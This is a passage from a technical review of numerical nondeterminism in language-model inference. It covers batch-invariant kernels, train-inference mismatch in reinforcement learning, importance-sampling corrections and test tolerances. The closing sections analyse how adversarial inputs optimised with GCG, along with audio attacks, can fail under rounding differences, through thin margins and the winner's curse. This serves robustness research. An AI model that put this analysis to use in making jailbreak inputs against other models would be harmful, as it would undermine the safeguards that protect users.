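In BF16, the median shift was 0.063. With ρ = 0.1, p is about 0.003, so an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 96% chance of diverging. Computing in FP32 reduced the median shift between two of the GPU types to 0.000018. The chance is then about 0.09% for 1,000 tokens, but it rises to 2.7% for the 30,000 tokens that a reasoning model may write. (These are rough figures that use a round value for ρ and the median shift. The predictions of Cooper and colleagues, which use the measured distributions, were typically about 1.5 times the observed rates.)

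Increasing precision tenfold reduces the number of flips to about a tenth, but never to zero. Cooper and colleagues conclude that there is "no safe precision short of exactness".

Yuan and colleagues measured how this affects benchmark results in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (NeurIPS 2025). They tested two reasoning models and two ordinary chat models on mathematics and programming problems, using greedy decoding. The table gives standard deviations on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, across their twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. Accuracy is in percentage points and length in tokens.

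| Model | Accuracy, BF16 | Accuracy, FP16 | Accuracy, FP32 | Length, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 |

The first two are the reasoning models. They write much longer answers, so they have more chances to diverge, and their top two tokens are often nearly tied. The figure of 9.15 points corresponds to fewer than three problems out of 30. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only 1.04 points, although more than 90% of its answers diverged at some point. Many of the diverging answers must have been equally right or equally wrong. Still, a reported gain of two or three points on AIME'24 from a single greedy run could be due to a different batch size.

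Yuan and colleagues propose computing in FP32, which reduced the share of diverging answers on MATH500 from over 90% to 2.2%. Because full FP32 doubles memory use and running time, their method LayerCast stores the weights of the linear layers (the large matrix products) in BF16 and converts each matrix to FP32 just before using it. This uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and keeps divergence below 3.4%, but the order of addition can still vary. When Cooper and colleagues ran the same matrix products through LayerCast on three types of GPU, none of the seven shapes they tried gave identical bits on all three.

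### Differences that hide faults

When two implementations should agree exactly, a single differing bit is evidence of a fault. This check is lost if they always differ a little, because a test that compares them must then allow some difference and will miss any bug whose effect is smaller.

A method that should produce no differences makes faults in an experiment easier to notice. Cooper and colleagues found one such fault in the chat template of Llama 3.2, which inserts the current date into the system prompt. When their experiments ran past midnight, runs that were supposed to be identical received different inputs, and up to 37.6% of prompts gave different answers on different GPUs for this reason alone. In ordinary BF16, between 31% and 86.67% of this model's answers differ across GPU types anyway, so the fault would have been easy to mistake for rounding.

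In *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, the developer monishver11 describes a vLLM test that requires exact equality. The test generates the same greedy answer with and without speculative decoding, a technique in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them together. The main model processes four tokens at a time with speculative decoding and one at a time without it. With batch invariance switched on, the two texts should match, and on most hardware they did. On NVIDIA's L4 GPUs, the test failed intermittently, and the possible causes included a scheduling bug and a failure of batch invariance. A test that allowed small differences might never have prompted the investigation.

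Instability in training is hard to diagnose because either a rounding difference or a flawed algorithm can cause it. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) gives as a reason for removing the numerical mismatch that it makes new algorithms, changes to the training environment and new kernels hard to debug. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports two independent training runs of Qwen3-8B with identical curves. When runs repeat exactly, researchers can change one thing and attribute the whole difference to it, at least for that run.

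### How batch-invariant kernels work

Thinking Machines Lab replaced the kernels for the three operations that contain long sums in a typical language model, so that the reduction order would stay the same at every batch size.

RMSNorm sums the squares of the numbers in each token's list. The lab's kernel gives each whole list to one GPU core, so some cores stay idle when there are fewer tokens than cores. An ordinary kernel would split a list among the idle cores, which changes the order of addition. The lab accepts the idle cores because small batches run quickly anyway.

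For matrix multiplication, it compiles a single kernel configuration, with one tile size and one hardware instruction, and uses that configuration for every shape. It never splits a sum between cores. These choices make matrix multiplication about 20% slower than with NVIDIA's own library, and the slowdown is greater for very small batches.

Attention needs two changes. First, the engine writes new keys and values into the cache before attention begins, so the kernel reads the same layout whether the cache previously held 999 tokens or none. Second, the kernel cuts the sequence into pieces of a fixed size, so a cache of 1,000 tokens always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

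The rest of the engine must keep these pieces whole. SGLang reads long prompts in chunks of, for example, up to 8,192 tokens. LMSYS describes a case with two 6,000-token prompts and pieces of 2,048 tokens. Normally the engine would fill the first chunk with all of the first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second, which splits the second prompt's second piece after 144 tokens. In deterministic mode, it takes only 2,048 tokens of the second prompt and leaves the rest for the next chunk.

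Random sampling can also be exactly reproducible. SGLang uses a seed to compute a random number for each candidate token, converts it to Gumbel noise, adds it to the token's logit, and picks the token with the highest total. Over many seeds, this selects each token in proportion to its softmax probability, but the same logits and seed always give the same token.

### Support and cost

Thinking Machines Lab timed Qwen3-8B generating 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each on one GPU. Standard vLLM took 26 seconds, the first deterministic version took 55, and an improved attention kernel reduced that to 42.

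Both major inference engines, vLLM and SGLang, now offer deterministic inference as an option. vLLM's documentation page, *Batch Invariance*, still labels the feature beta. An earlier version of the page listed only NVIDIA's H100 generation and newer, while the current one includes older NVIDIA GPUs and some from AMD and Intel. SGLang's mode, described in *Deterministic Inference*, is off by default. It works with several attention kernels, though one common kernel cannot reuse cached prompt prefixes in this mode.

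Several groups have looked for methods with less overhead. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that results vary because engines switch between kernels as the batch changes. Their system holds constant the few values that determine which kernel is used. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the batch shape constant, and the engine can fill empty places with padding. This can work with ordinary kernels as long as they are position-invariant, meaning that at a given batch shape, a request gets the same result wherever it sits in the batch and whatever other requests are in it. *CoRun* (2026) distinguishes this property from batch invariance.

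| Method | Measured by | Model | Time relative to normal mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| First deterministic vLLM | Thinking Machines Lab | Qwen3-8B | 2.1× |
| With improved attention | Thinking Machines Lab | Qwen3-8B | 1.6× |
| SGLang's mode, 2025 | LMSYS | Qwen3-8B | 1.24–1.55× |
| vLLM's mode | *BlockLock* | Qwen3-8B and 14B | over 2× |
| Constant batch shape | *BlockLock* | Qwen3-8B and 14B | 1.05–1.07× |
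| vLLM's and SGLang's modes | Xin and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.67–10.3× |
| Detent | Xin and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.04–1.17× |

The hardware and workloads differ, so only rows from the same source are directly comparable. The 2026 figures for the built-in modes come from people who propose alternatives to them, so they warrant some caution. Even so, the objection that exact reproducibility is too slow has weakened, provided the faster methods perform similarly outside their developers' tests.

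Averages also don't show how one request that needs a deterministic answer can slow down others on a shared server. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a batch of eleven requests with only one such request. The whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and total throughput fell by 56%. LMSYS recommended its mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility, and commercial services seem unlikely to turn on the built-in modes for everyone given this slowdown.

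### Different numbers of GPUs

Batch invariance does not ensure that a model gives the same result on two GPUs as on four. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding et al., 2026) extends exact agreement to this case. Tensor parallelism is the usual way to divide a model among the GPUs of one server. For some matrices, each GPU computes complete sums for its share of the outputs, so the number of GPUs makes no difference. For other matrices, such as the last one in each attention block, each GPU computes only part of every sum, so the number of GPUs affects the order of addition.

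Suppose the terms are 4, 1, 1 and 256, and every addition rounds to BF16. One GPU adding from the left gets

((4 + 1) + 1) + 256 = 262,

which is exact. With two terms on each of two GPUs, 4 + 1 gives 5 and 1 + 256 gives 257, which rounds to 256. Adding 5 and 256 gives 261, which rounds to 260.

Zhang and colleagues fix the grouping as a binary tree. They add neighbouring terms in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on:

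(4 + 1) + (1 + 256).

One GPU can compute the whole tree, two can compute a branch each, and four can start with a term each. The operations are the same in all three cases, so the result is always 260. This works for any power-of-two number of GPUs, as long as each GPU holds a complete branch. In the real kernels, the leaves of the tree are tiles of a matrix product, and a matching routine adds the partial results across GPUs in the same pattern.

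The tests covered twelve configurations, with one, two, four or eight GPUs and three batch sizes, using random sampling with fixed seeds. On AIME'24, Qwen3-8B gave an average of 12 different answers per problem in ordinary BF16, 7.87 with batch-invariant kernels, and 1 with the tree added. The 7.87 is close to the eight one would expect, because the batch-invariant kernels gave one answer for all batch sizes on one GPU and another on two, but on four and eight GPUs each batch size could give a different answer.

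The probabilities are even clearer evidence that batch invariance helps little here. At every position, Zhang and colleagues measured the largest difference between configurations in the probabilities of the top five tokens. For Qwen3-8B on AIME'24, this difference averaged 0.0100 in ordinary BF16 and 0.0091 with batch-invariant kernels. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average rose slightly with those kernels, from 0.0265 to 0.0275. With the tree, it was exactly zero for both models. The complete method was 22% to 63% slower than ordinary inference on four GPUs.

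### Matching the training implementation

In reinforcement learning, a serving implementation generates answers, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and a training implementation adjusts the weights to make highly rewarded answers more likely. Zhang and colleagues write the simplest version of the update as

θ ← θ + μ · E[R(a) ∇ log π_train(a, θ)],

where θ stands for the weights, μ for the step size and R(a) for the reward of the generated text a. The mathematics assumes that a comes from the same distribution π_train, in which case the training is *on-policy*. If a comes from a serving implementation with slightly different probabilities, the average is over the wrong distribution, even though the weights are identical.

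Thinking Machines Lab compared three training runs on mathematics problems. With the usual mismatch and no correction, the reward collapsed partway through, at about the same time as the KL divergence between the two implementations rose sharply. With bitwise agreement, the divergence stayed at zero and training went smoothly. The third run kept the mismatch but corrected for it by importance weighting, and it also went smoothly, so exact agreement was enough to prevent the collapse but wasn't necessary.

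To get the same agreement with vLLM on four GPUs, Zhang and colleagues installed their matrix kernels in both vLLM and FSDP, a PyTorch system that spreads training over several GPUs. They also gave FSDP the same attention kernel as vLLM, and vLLM's code for RMSNorm, RoPE and the activation function. Batch-invariant kernels alone had reduced the gap in per-token probabilities only slightly, but the full set of changes eliminated it.

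They then trained Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. After training, it answered 73% of test questions correctly under exact agreement, 68% with batch-invariant kernels and 60% in ordinary BF16. This order is consistent with the argument, but the test set had only 64 questions. The gap between 73% and 68% is about three questions, and each score has a standard error of about six percentage points. These results are therefore weak evidence that exactness improves the final model.

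Other groups have since built trainers that match the inference engine. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* demonstrates one for Qwen3-1.7B using the training library TorchTitan, and PyTorch's *torch.compile for TorchTitan RL* (2026) lists bitwise agreement as a released feature. Xin and colleagues report that matching added only 3% to the time needed to generate each token, and that training stayed stable where it had collapsed under the standard settings.

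Exact agreement would also simplify research on adversarial inputs. The disagreement d between the two implementations would be zero, so an input that succeeds in one by any margin would also succeed in the other. If it failed there, the researcher could rule out rounding as the cause. Batch invariance is useful even within one implementation, because a method such as GCG scores many candidates together, while a later test may run the best one alone.

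### One agreed result

Two implementations can agree exactly on an inaccurate number. In the four-term example, the tree always gives 260, while the less consistent method gives the correct 262 on one GPU. Cooper and colleagues built kernels that produce identical bits for the linear layers on three types of NVIDIA GPU, then compared the kernels' outputs with a 64-bit reference. The relative error was around 10⁻⁷, the same level as LayerCast's, although LayerCast does not fix the summation order.

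The same problem affects benchmark scores. A deterministic engine returns the same AIME'24 score every time, but another equally valid reduction order might give a score several points higher or lower. The engine hides this sensitivity without reducing it. Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32 for single greedy runs, but when there is enough computing power, they prefer random sampling over many runs, reported as a mean with error bars. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in BF16, increasing the number of runs from 16 to 64 reduced the standard deviation between configurations from 1.72 to 0.37 points.

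Sharing code to get exact agreement can also make a comparison less likely to catch bugs. Independent implementations are unlikely to contain the same bug, so a disagreement between them can reveal one. If the trainer takes its RMSNorm and RoPE code from vLLM, a mistake in that code will affect both the trainer and vLLM, and their outputs will still match exactly.

Exact agreement across different hardware remains difficult. The specialised matrix units in NVIDIA's GPUs handle intermediate results in undocumented ways that vary between generations. Cooper and colleagues avoid these units in the linear layers and use ordinary FP32 operations, whose results an international standard defines to the last bit. They didn't replace the attention kernel, though, and only 9.6% of the margins were bitwise equal between the H100 and the other two GPUs. These differences changed the text of only one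 GSM8K answer and didn't change its final result. Whether the method works across GPUs from different manufacturers is an open question.

Outsiders cannot match their implementation to that of a closed commercial model, because they don't have the weights and cannot choose the kernels, the batch or the type of GPU. A researcher who optimises an input on an open model and sends it to such a service cannot make d zero, and can measure it directly only if the service reports its scores.

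## The case for tolerating small differences

Engineers can keep numerical differences from doing harm without eliminating them, by measuring them, holding them below a limit, or correcting for their effect. In the comparison at Thinking Machines Lab, the training run with a correction went as smoothly as the one with bitwise agreement. A correction also works when two implementations share no kernels and run on different hardware, as long as both output the probability of each token.

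Differences that change individual answers often leave average quality unaffected. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on competition problems from AIME'24, with 32 answers per problem and up to 32,000 tokens per answer. The model scored 29.9% in BF16, 30.9% in FP16 and 28.4% in FP32. FP32 is the most precise of these formats and had the lowest score, but gaps of this size could easily be chance.

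Reinforcement learning is a harder test because errors can build up as each update changes the model that generates the next set of answers. It also supplies the best measurements, because the serving implementation generates the answers and the training implementation recomputes the probability of every token. Researchers can therefore compare the two on millions of tokens with identical weights.

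### The difference in log-odds

Let q be the probability that the serving implementation gives a token it has generated, and p the probability that the training implementation gives the same token. The ratio k = p/q measures their disagreement, but it also depends on how confident the model is. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two influences by using log-odds. The odds of a token are its probability divided by the probability of all other tokens together, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The difference in log-odds between the implementations is

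e = ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q)).

Taking exponentials and rearranging gives

(1 − q) / q = exp(e) · (1 − p) / p.

Since 1/q = 1 + (1 − q)/q, multiplying by p gives the ratio:

k = p + (1 − p) exp(e).

If e = 0.1, exp(e) is about 1.105. For a token with p = 0.99, k is 0.99 + 0.01 × 1.105, or about 1.001. For a token with p = 0.1, k is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1.105, or about 1.095. The same numerical disagreement therefore causes a relative change of about 0.1% in the first token's probability and almost 10% in the second's.

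If the implementations differ only in this token's logit, the log-odds difference e equals the difference in that logit. If no logit differs by more than ε, |e| is at most 2ε. For small e, k − 1 is roughly (1 − p)e, which is why the earlier bound on changes in log-probability includes the factor 1 − p.

Yu and colleagues measured e between Transformers and vLLM, both in BF16, for the dense model Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, which uses all its weights for every token, and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B-Chat. They used about 12 million tokens for each model.

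| Log-odds difference e | Dense | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 99% of tokens differ by less than | 0.34 | 1.06 |
| 99.9% of tokens differ by less than | 0.69 | 2.04 |
| Share of tokens that differ by more than 1 | 0.028% | 1.13% |
| Largest difference | 2.13 | 19.38 |

The worked example with e = 0.1 is therefore typical for the dense model. The mixture-of-experts model has a standard deviation three times as large, but the two models differ most in their extreme values. A difference of 19.38 means that the odds of the token in one implementation were about 260 million times its odds in the other.

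Expert routing accounts for part of this. Yu and colleagues recorded which experts each implementation selected in the model's 24 expert layers at 6,000 positions. The selections differed in 3.7 layers on average and agreed in all 24 at 8% of positions. The standard deviation of the difference in a single token's log-probability was 0.24 where all selections agreed and 0.46 where at least seven layers disagreed. Even 0.24 is three times the figure for the dense model. Differences in expert selection at earlier tokens may explain the remainder, since they affect the keys and values that later tokens use, but the measurements cannot confirm this.

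For an optimised input, e can serve as the disagreement d between two implementations. A target token with a probability of 90.5% has log-odds of about 2.25, so its probability falls below one half in the second implementation only if the log-odds drop by more than 2.25. None of the measured tokens in the dense model differed by that much, and in the mixture-of-experts model only about one in a thousand differed by more than 2. But these tokens came from ordinary generated text, and the two implementations may disagree more on an optimised input because it is unusual text.

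### Truncated importance sampling

Importance sampling corrects for sampling from the wrong distribution by weighting each item. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.20 in the serving implementation and 0.25 in the training implementation. In 100 samples it appears about 20 times. With a weight of 0.25/0.20 = 1.25, those 20 appearances count as 25, the number expected from the training implementation. The weight is the ratio k, and in reinforcement learning it multiplies the token's contribution to the gradient.

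This correction is exact on average for each token, given the text before it, but rare tokens can make it vary widely. If p is 0.5 and q is 0.0001, the token appears about once in 10,000 samples and then has a weight of 5,000. Most batches contain no such token, but a single one is enough to dominate a batch. Yu and colleagues found that, in a mixture-of-experts model after reinforcement learning, tokens with k above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the variance in k. Their upper bound on the gradient error was more than twenty times as high with exact weights as with no correction.

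Truncated importance sampling limits the weight to a cap C:

weight = min(k, C).

With a cap of C = 2, the weight of 5,000 becomes 2. This removes most of the variance, but the token counts for much less than it should, so the average gradient is biased. A lower cap reduces variance further and adds more bias. When Yu and colleagues lowered C from 2 to 1.13 for Qwen1.5-MoE, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 31.4% to 8.9%, below the untrained model's 28.9%.

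The identity shows that a fixed cap introduces bias mostly for unlikely tokens, although the size of e depends only weakly on p. A cap of 2 takes effect once e exceeds about 0.75 at p = 0.1, but only above 4.6 at p = 0.99. Yu and colleagues propose a cap of 1 + 2.3(1 − p), which takes effect at e = 1.19 for any token with p up to 0.995. Their cap limits the weight to 3.07 at p = 0.1 and to 1.023 at p = 0.99.

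They compared the methods on three mixture-of-experts models. The figures are average accuracy on the five benchmarks, in percent, over three training runs.

| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.99 | 35.83 | 68.26 |
| Exact ratio | 32.48 | 35.47 | 68.72 |
| Fixed cap | 31.40 | 36.02 | 69.14 |
| Cap that depends on p | 34.78 | 37.16 | 69.88 |

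The new cap had the highest average for all three models. Its lead over the best competing method, which the table omits, was only 0.4 to 0.7 points, about the same as the spread between runs. The results are better evidence that some correction helps than that this one is the best.

If a correction works, engineers can accept a larger numerical difference in return for speed. Qiu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FP8-RL*, generated answers in FP8 and trained in BF16. For Qwen3-8B-Base, accuracy closely followed that of an all-BF16 run throughout training when they applied a correction with a cap of 2, and was noticeably lower without it. Generating a token took roughly 10% to 20% less time with this model and 30% to 50% less with a larger mixture-of-experts model. Engineers would lose this saving if they required generation to match a BF16 trainer exactly.

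### More precision with FP16

A correction weights the tokens but does not change the two sets of probabilities. Qi and colleagues instead reduce the difference between them by using FP16 for both training and serving. FP16's relative rounding error is an eighth of BF16's.

The ratios of individual tokens multiply over a whole answer. If each token's ratio were 1.001, the ratio for a 5,000-token answer would be 1.001⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 148. The measured mismatch for whole answers grew with their length in BF16 and was about 24 times smaller in FP16.

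A reduction of more than eight is plausible because a sum over many tokens contains two kinds of difference. Random differences partly cancel and should shrink in proportion to the rounding error, by a factor of eight. The average difference per token, which is the KL divergence, depends on the square of the rounding error and could shrink by a factor of up to 64. (This explanation is a calculation from the number formats and does not come from the paper.)

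To test the effect on training, Qi and colleagues selected 1,460 mathematics problems that their model solved between 20% and 80% of the time. Since the model could already solve every problem some of the time, a sound training method should bring accuracy close to 100%. In BF16 without a correction, accuracy peaked at 73% in one training framework and 84% in another, then collapsed. Correcting with token-level truncated importance sampling raised the peaks to 82% and 88%, but these runs collapsed too.

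The token-level correction ignores how the text reached each token. The weight of the 500th token accounts only for that token's two probabilities, although the serving implementation also chose the 499 tokens before it. A correction for the whole answer accounts for all of them. Qi and colleagues tested a version in BF16 that discards answers whose ratio exceeds 3. It remained stable but learned slowly and reached at most 95%. FP16 reached 99%, even with a simple training algorithm.

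Very small gradients can round to zero in FP16 because its range is narrow. Training programs avoid this by multiplying the loss by a large number before computing the gradients, then dividing the gradients by the same number. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that overflow may still cause problems in extremely large models.

The benefit also varies between experiments. Qi and colleagues report more stable training and higher accuracy with FP16 in a mixture-of-experts model, but Yu and colleagues found that FP16 alone raised average accuracy by only 0.03 to 0.27 points. The difference may be partly because FP16 doesn't force the implementations to select the same experts, though the two groups also used different training problems.

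### Compiled and eager execution

An experiment by Ke and colleagues suggests that low precision is only part of the cause of the mismatch, although Qi and colleagues call it the root cause. Ke and colleagues left everything in BF16 and changed how the programs executed a model. In *eager* mode, a program runs each operation when it reaches it in the code. In *compiled* mode, a compiler first examines a larger part of the model and fuses operations where it can, which changes where rounding happens.

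They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on a filtered set of problems like that of Qi and colleagues, with vLLM for serving and Transformers for training. Each program ran in either mode, which gave four pairings:

| vLLM (serving) | Transformers (training) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled | Compiled | Stable |
| Eager | Eager | Stable |
| Compiled | Eager | Collapse |
| Eager | Compiled | Collapse |

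In both crossed pairings, accuracy improved at first and then fell, while the KL divergence between the implementations rose. One of these pairings, compiled vLLM with eager Transformers, uses both programs' default settings.

Eager execution rounds more intermediate values to BF16 than compiled execution does. Training was stable with both programs in eager mode, even though that pairing should have been the most vulnerable if low precision alone caused the collapse. With Transformers in eager mode, switching vLLM from compiled to eager was enough to make training stable. Even in the matched pairings, a small KL divergence between the programs remained throughout.

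The results for FP16 and for matched execution are compatible. Higher precision shrinks every rounding difference, including any that harm training. Matching the execution modes removes some differences completely and leaves others at full size. Both approaches can work if only some of the differences are harmful.

### Aligning only the position encoding

Ke and colleagues then tried to find out how little they needed to align. They left vLLM unchanged and kept intermediate values in FP32 only in the Transformers code for RoPE, the position encoding, including the normalisation just before it in models that have one. The output was still BF16. At fixed weights, this reduced the KL divergence only slightly:

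| Model | KL per token, default | KL per token, RoPE aligned | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.000654 | 0.000510 | 22.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.000745 | 0.000719 | 3.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.000376 | 0.000342 | 8.9% |

Yet the change prevented collapse in all three models and in a fourth, Qwen3-4B-Base, while the default BF16 setup collapsed in all four. A run with batch-invariant kernels and no mismatch was also stable, as expected. Aligning RoPE increased training computation time by 0.9% to 2.0%, compared with 5.3% to 10.9% for aligning all three places where fusion changes the rounding.

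Training was stable for Qwen3-1.7B even though 96.6% of the measured divergence remained, so the structure of a difference can evidently matter more than its average size. Ke and colleagues suggest that errors in some parts of a model affect training updates more than errors in others.

They also looked at where values fall between neighbouring BF16 numbers before rounding. If values are spread evenly across each gap, upward and downward rounding errors cancel on average. If most lie a quarter of the way up, most will round down, and the errors add up. On a scale where zero means an even spread, most of the signals they examined scored below 0.001, but the products inside RoPE scored 0.05 to 0.19 and the sums before RMSNorm scored about 0.45. Uneven rounding may contribute to the harm, but it can't explain all of it, because aligning RoPE was enough even though the sums before RMSNorm were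 more uneven.

Ke and colleagues didn't train a model with only the residual addition and RMSNorm aligned, though in Qwen3-8B-Base this change reduced the KL divergence by 7.1%, almost as much as aligning RoPE. If training had still collapsed, the case that RoPE is special would be much stronger, whereas if it hadn't, a small reduction in the divergence from almost any part of the model might be enough. All their models are also Qwen models or derived from them, and they trained only on math problems.

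Li, Zhou and Lan provide separate evidence that the size of a numerical difference alone is a poor guide to its effect. They trained Qwen3-0.6B for 40 steps on an arithmetic game, using an FP8 serving implementation that differed from the trainer by about 0.02 nats (units of natural logarithm) per token. Over long answers, the differences added up to a steady 8.9 nats. Training without a correction reached 26.4% accuracy. Subtracting the average gradient under the serving implementation's probabilities raised accuracy to 46.5%, the same as training without the mismatch.

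When the mismatch came from outdated weights in the serving implementation, the same correction failed once the total difference per answer had grown to about the same size as in the FP8 runs, and accuracy ended at 12.2%. The rounding mismatch stayed roughly constant, so the correction could keep removing its main effect, but the mismatch from outdated weights grew with every update, and the remaining error fed into the next update.

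Mixture-of-experts models may not fit this division as neatly. Qiu and colleagues found that the mismatch in their models grew during training in both BF16 and FP8, which they attribute to inconsistent expert selection. The size of the mismatch also depended on where the rounding occurred. With the router in FP8, the KL divergence rose to about 0.004 early in training. Keeping only the router in BF16 brought the divergence close to that of the BF16 run, and moving the router to FP32 reduced it little further.

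A low average divergence between implementations on ordinary text can mislead an attacker or a tester, because an optimised input may depend on a few tokens where the divergence could be much larger.

### Setting a tolerance

A sensible tolerance therefore has to account for more than the average, and it needs a suitable scale. Suppose a test accepts any token whose log-probability differs by at most 0.05. By Yu and colleagues' identity, this allows a positive e of up to 1.8 for a token with p = 0.99 but only 0.055 for one with p = 0.1. The standard deviation of e in their dense model was 0.10, so the test would reject many unlikely tokens for ordinary rounding while accepting differences far outside the normal range for likely ones.

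A limit on e affects both kinds of token alike. In the mixture-of-experts model, the typical size of e varied by less than a factor of two while 1 − p varied across six orders of magnitude. To pass 99.9% of tokens, the limit would have to be about 0.7 for the dense model and about 2 for the mixture-of-experts model. When p is very close to 1, however, the stored log-probabilities are too coarse to give a reliable e. Yu and colleagues treat any value of 1 − p below 0.005 as 0.005 when they set their cap. Without this adjustment, their method did worse than no correction.

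Supporters of exact agreement can reply that any such limit also admits errors that are not rounding. A bug that shifts every log-odds value by 0.1 would easily pass a limit of 2 per token. Averaging can expose this bug, because with a standard deviation of 0.29 and 10,000 independent tokens, the standard error of the mean is about 0.003, far below 0.1. But a bug that changes e by 5 at one token in 10,000 would move the mean by only 0.0005, and the single extreme token might go unnoticed among the naturally large differences of a mixture-of-experts model. An exact comparison would catch both bugs, provided the two programs don't share the faulty code.

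Corrections can also hide bugs. Importance sampling uses only p and q, so it gives a token the same weight whether the gap between them comes from rounding or from a wrong attention mask. Training might succeed while the fault remains in the serving implementation, which is the one people use. Qi and colleagues point out that even without a bug, a correction adapts the model's weights to the training implementation, and those weights are not necessarily the best for serving.

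A tolerance and a bitwise comparison of scores both miss some errors. For example, Li, Zhou and Lan describe training systems that filter answers by their reward or postpone long ones to a later batch. The batch then no longer represents what the model writes, even if the two implementations agree on the probability of every token in it.

The number format limits how strict a tolerance can be. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, found that tolerances wide enough for BF16 rounding can leave room for deliberate changes to a computation, while FP32 tolerances leave far less. Engineers could test an implementation in FP32 with a strict limit and then run it in BF16 for speed. The BF16 version would still need its own test with a wider limit, because the kernels may differ.

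## The case that rounding differences break optimised inputs

A tolerance that is harmless for ordinary text may be too loose for an optimised input. Ordinary inputs lie at all distances from a decision boundary, but an attack searches for an input on a particular side and may stop as soon as it finds one. That input could then fail in a second implementation because its margin is very small, because favourable rounding errors helped it get selected, or because its success depends on many tokens all being correct. The worked examples of these mechanisms are arithmetic, not published measurements, unless a source is named.

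### Thin margins

Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to give a chosen class a probability above 0.5, and the search stops at the first input that achieves this, with a probability of 0.501. The log-odds are ln(0.501/0.499), or about 0.004. If the log-odds in a second implementation are 0.005 lower, the probability falls to about 0.4998 and the attack fails. The same shift would barely change a probability of 0.9, which has log-odds of 2.2.

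Real implementations often differ by more than 0.005. In the dense model that Yu and colleagues measured, the differences had a standard deviation of 0.10. If they followed a normal distribution centred on zero, an input with a margin of 0.004 would fail in the second implementation 48% of the time. The failure rate would be 16% for a margin of 0.1 and about 0.1% for a margin of 0.3. The real distribution has heavier tails, since 1% of the tokens differed by more than 0.34 and only 0.07% would under a normal distribution. The failure rate for a margin of 0.3 would therefore be higher than 0.1%.

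A search can run for a long time and still end with a thin margin, if it also tries to keep the change to the input small. Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, use an attack of this kind on speech recognition. It adds noise δ to a recording x so that the model f transcribes a chosen phrase y, by minimising

c · L(f(x + δ), y) + ‖δ‖²,

where L is the loss for the phrase and c sets the balance between the two terms. Once the model transcribes the phrase, a larger margin reduces the first term only slightly, while quieter noise reduces the second. The search may then give up margin in exchange for less noise. Projected gradient descent on images has no such penalty, so it tends to end further past the boundary.

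In low precision, the margin can even be zero. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) report in *The Silent Hyperparameter* that when two tokens have the same FP16 logit, PyTorch picks the one with the lower number in the vocabulary, whereas the inference engine LMDeploy picks whichever one its parallel kernel happens to return. When they changed LMDeploy to follow PyTorch's rule, one reasoning model's score on GPQA, a set of 198 science questions, fell by 3.5 percentage points, or seven questions. In other settings the change made little or no difference.

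### Selection by a noisy score

GCG computes the loss of many candidate texts and keeps the one with the lowest value. Each computed loss is the exact loss plus a rounding error, so the winner is likely to be a candidate whose rounding error lowered its computed loss. Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse.

If 512 candidates are equally good and their measured losses have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the lowest error is about 3σ below zero on average, so the winner's measured loss is about 3σ too low. In a second implementation with its own independent errors, the same candidate's loss would be about 3σ higher on average, or 0.03 higher if σ = 0.01. This gap grows slowly with the number of candidates and would be about 4.6σ for 256,000, roughly the total in 500 rounds of 512.

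Real candidates aren't equally good, and this makes the effect much smaller. Suppose their exact losses also follow a normal distribution, with standard deviation s. The winner is then about 3√(s² + σ²) below the average, but rounding accounts for only σ²/(s² + σ²) of this advantage. The winner's expected rounding error is the product of the two:

3σ² / √(s² + σ²).

If s is ten times σ, this is about 0.3σ, a tenth of the effect for equal candidates. Changing a token usually changes the meaning of a text, so s is probably much larger than σ for most of a search. The selection effect should matter mainly when several of the best candidates have nearly the same loss.

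Rounding errors aren't independent either. GCG's candidates differ from each other in only a token or two, so they may share part of their error, and an error that all candidates share doesn't affect which one GCG selects. Two implementations that use some of the same kernels may also share errors, in which case part of the advantage that rounding gave the selected candidate would carry over to the second implementation.

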